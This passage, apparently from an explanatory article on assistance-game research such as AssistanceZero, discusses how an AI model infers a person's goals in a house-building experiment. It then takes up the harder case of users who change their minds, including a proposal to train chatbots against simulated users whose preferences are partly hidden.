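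But everyone in these experiments already knew what they wanted to build. The simulated person received the plan of the house at the start, and the real participants saw it on the screen as a transparent blueprint. Each participant also built the same house five times, the first time for practice, so they knew it well before any assistant joined them. When a participant removed a block, the assistant could therefore safely conclude that the block was wrong. If Ana were designing her own house, she might remove a wall just to see how the room looked without it, which wouldn't necessarily mean the wall was wrong.

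Covering Ana's case would make the assistant's task much harder, because it would also have to track what she currently believes she wants. Chan names this as the main technical difficulty he faced in 2017, even with only a few arms. AssistanceZero's network predicts the person's next move from everything that has happened so far, so in principle it could learn to anticipate changes of mind without explicitly representing her beliefs. To learn this, it would have to train with a simulated person who changes her mind realistically.

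The researchers suggest training chatbots the same way. A language model would play a user with a particular task, the assistant would have to work out the task, and another language model would judge the result. This would reward the assistant for asking good questions. But the simulated user would again know her task from the start. To represent a user who is still learning what she wants, the designers could hide part of her taste from the model that plays her and reveal it only through the drafts she sees. She might ask for open shelves in her kitchen, then see the assistant's drawing and discover that she dislikes them.
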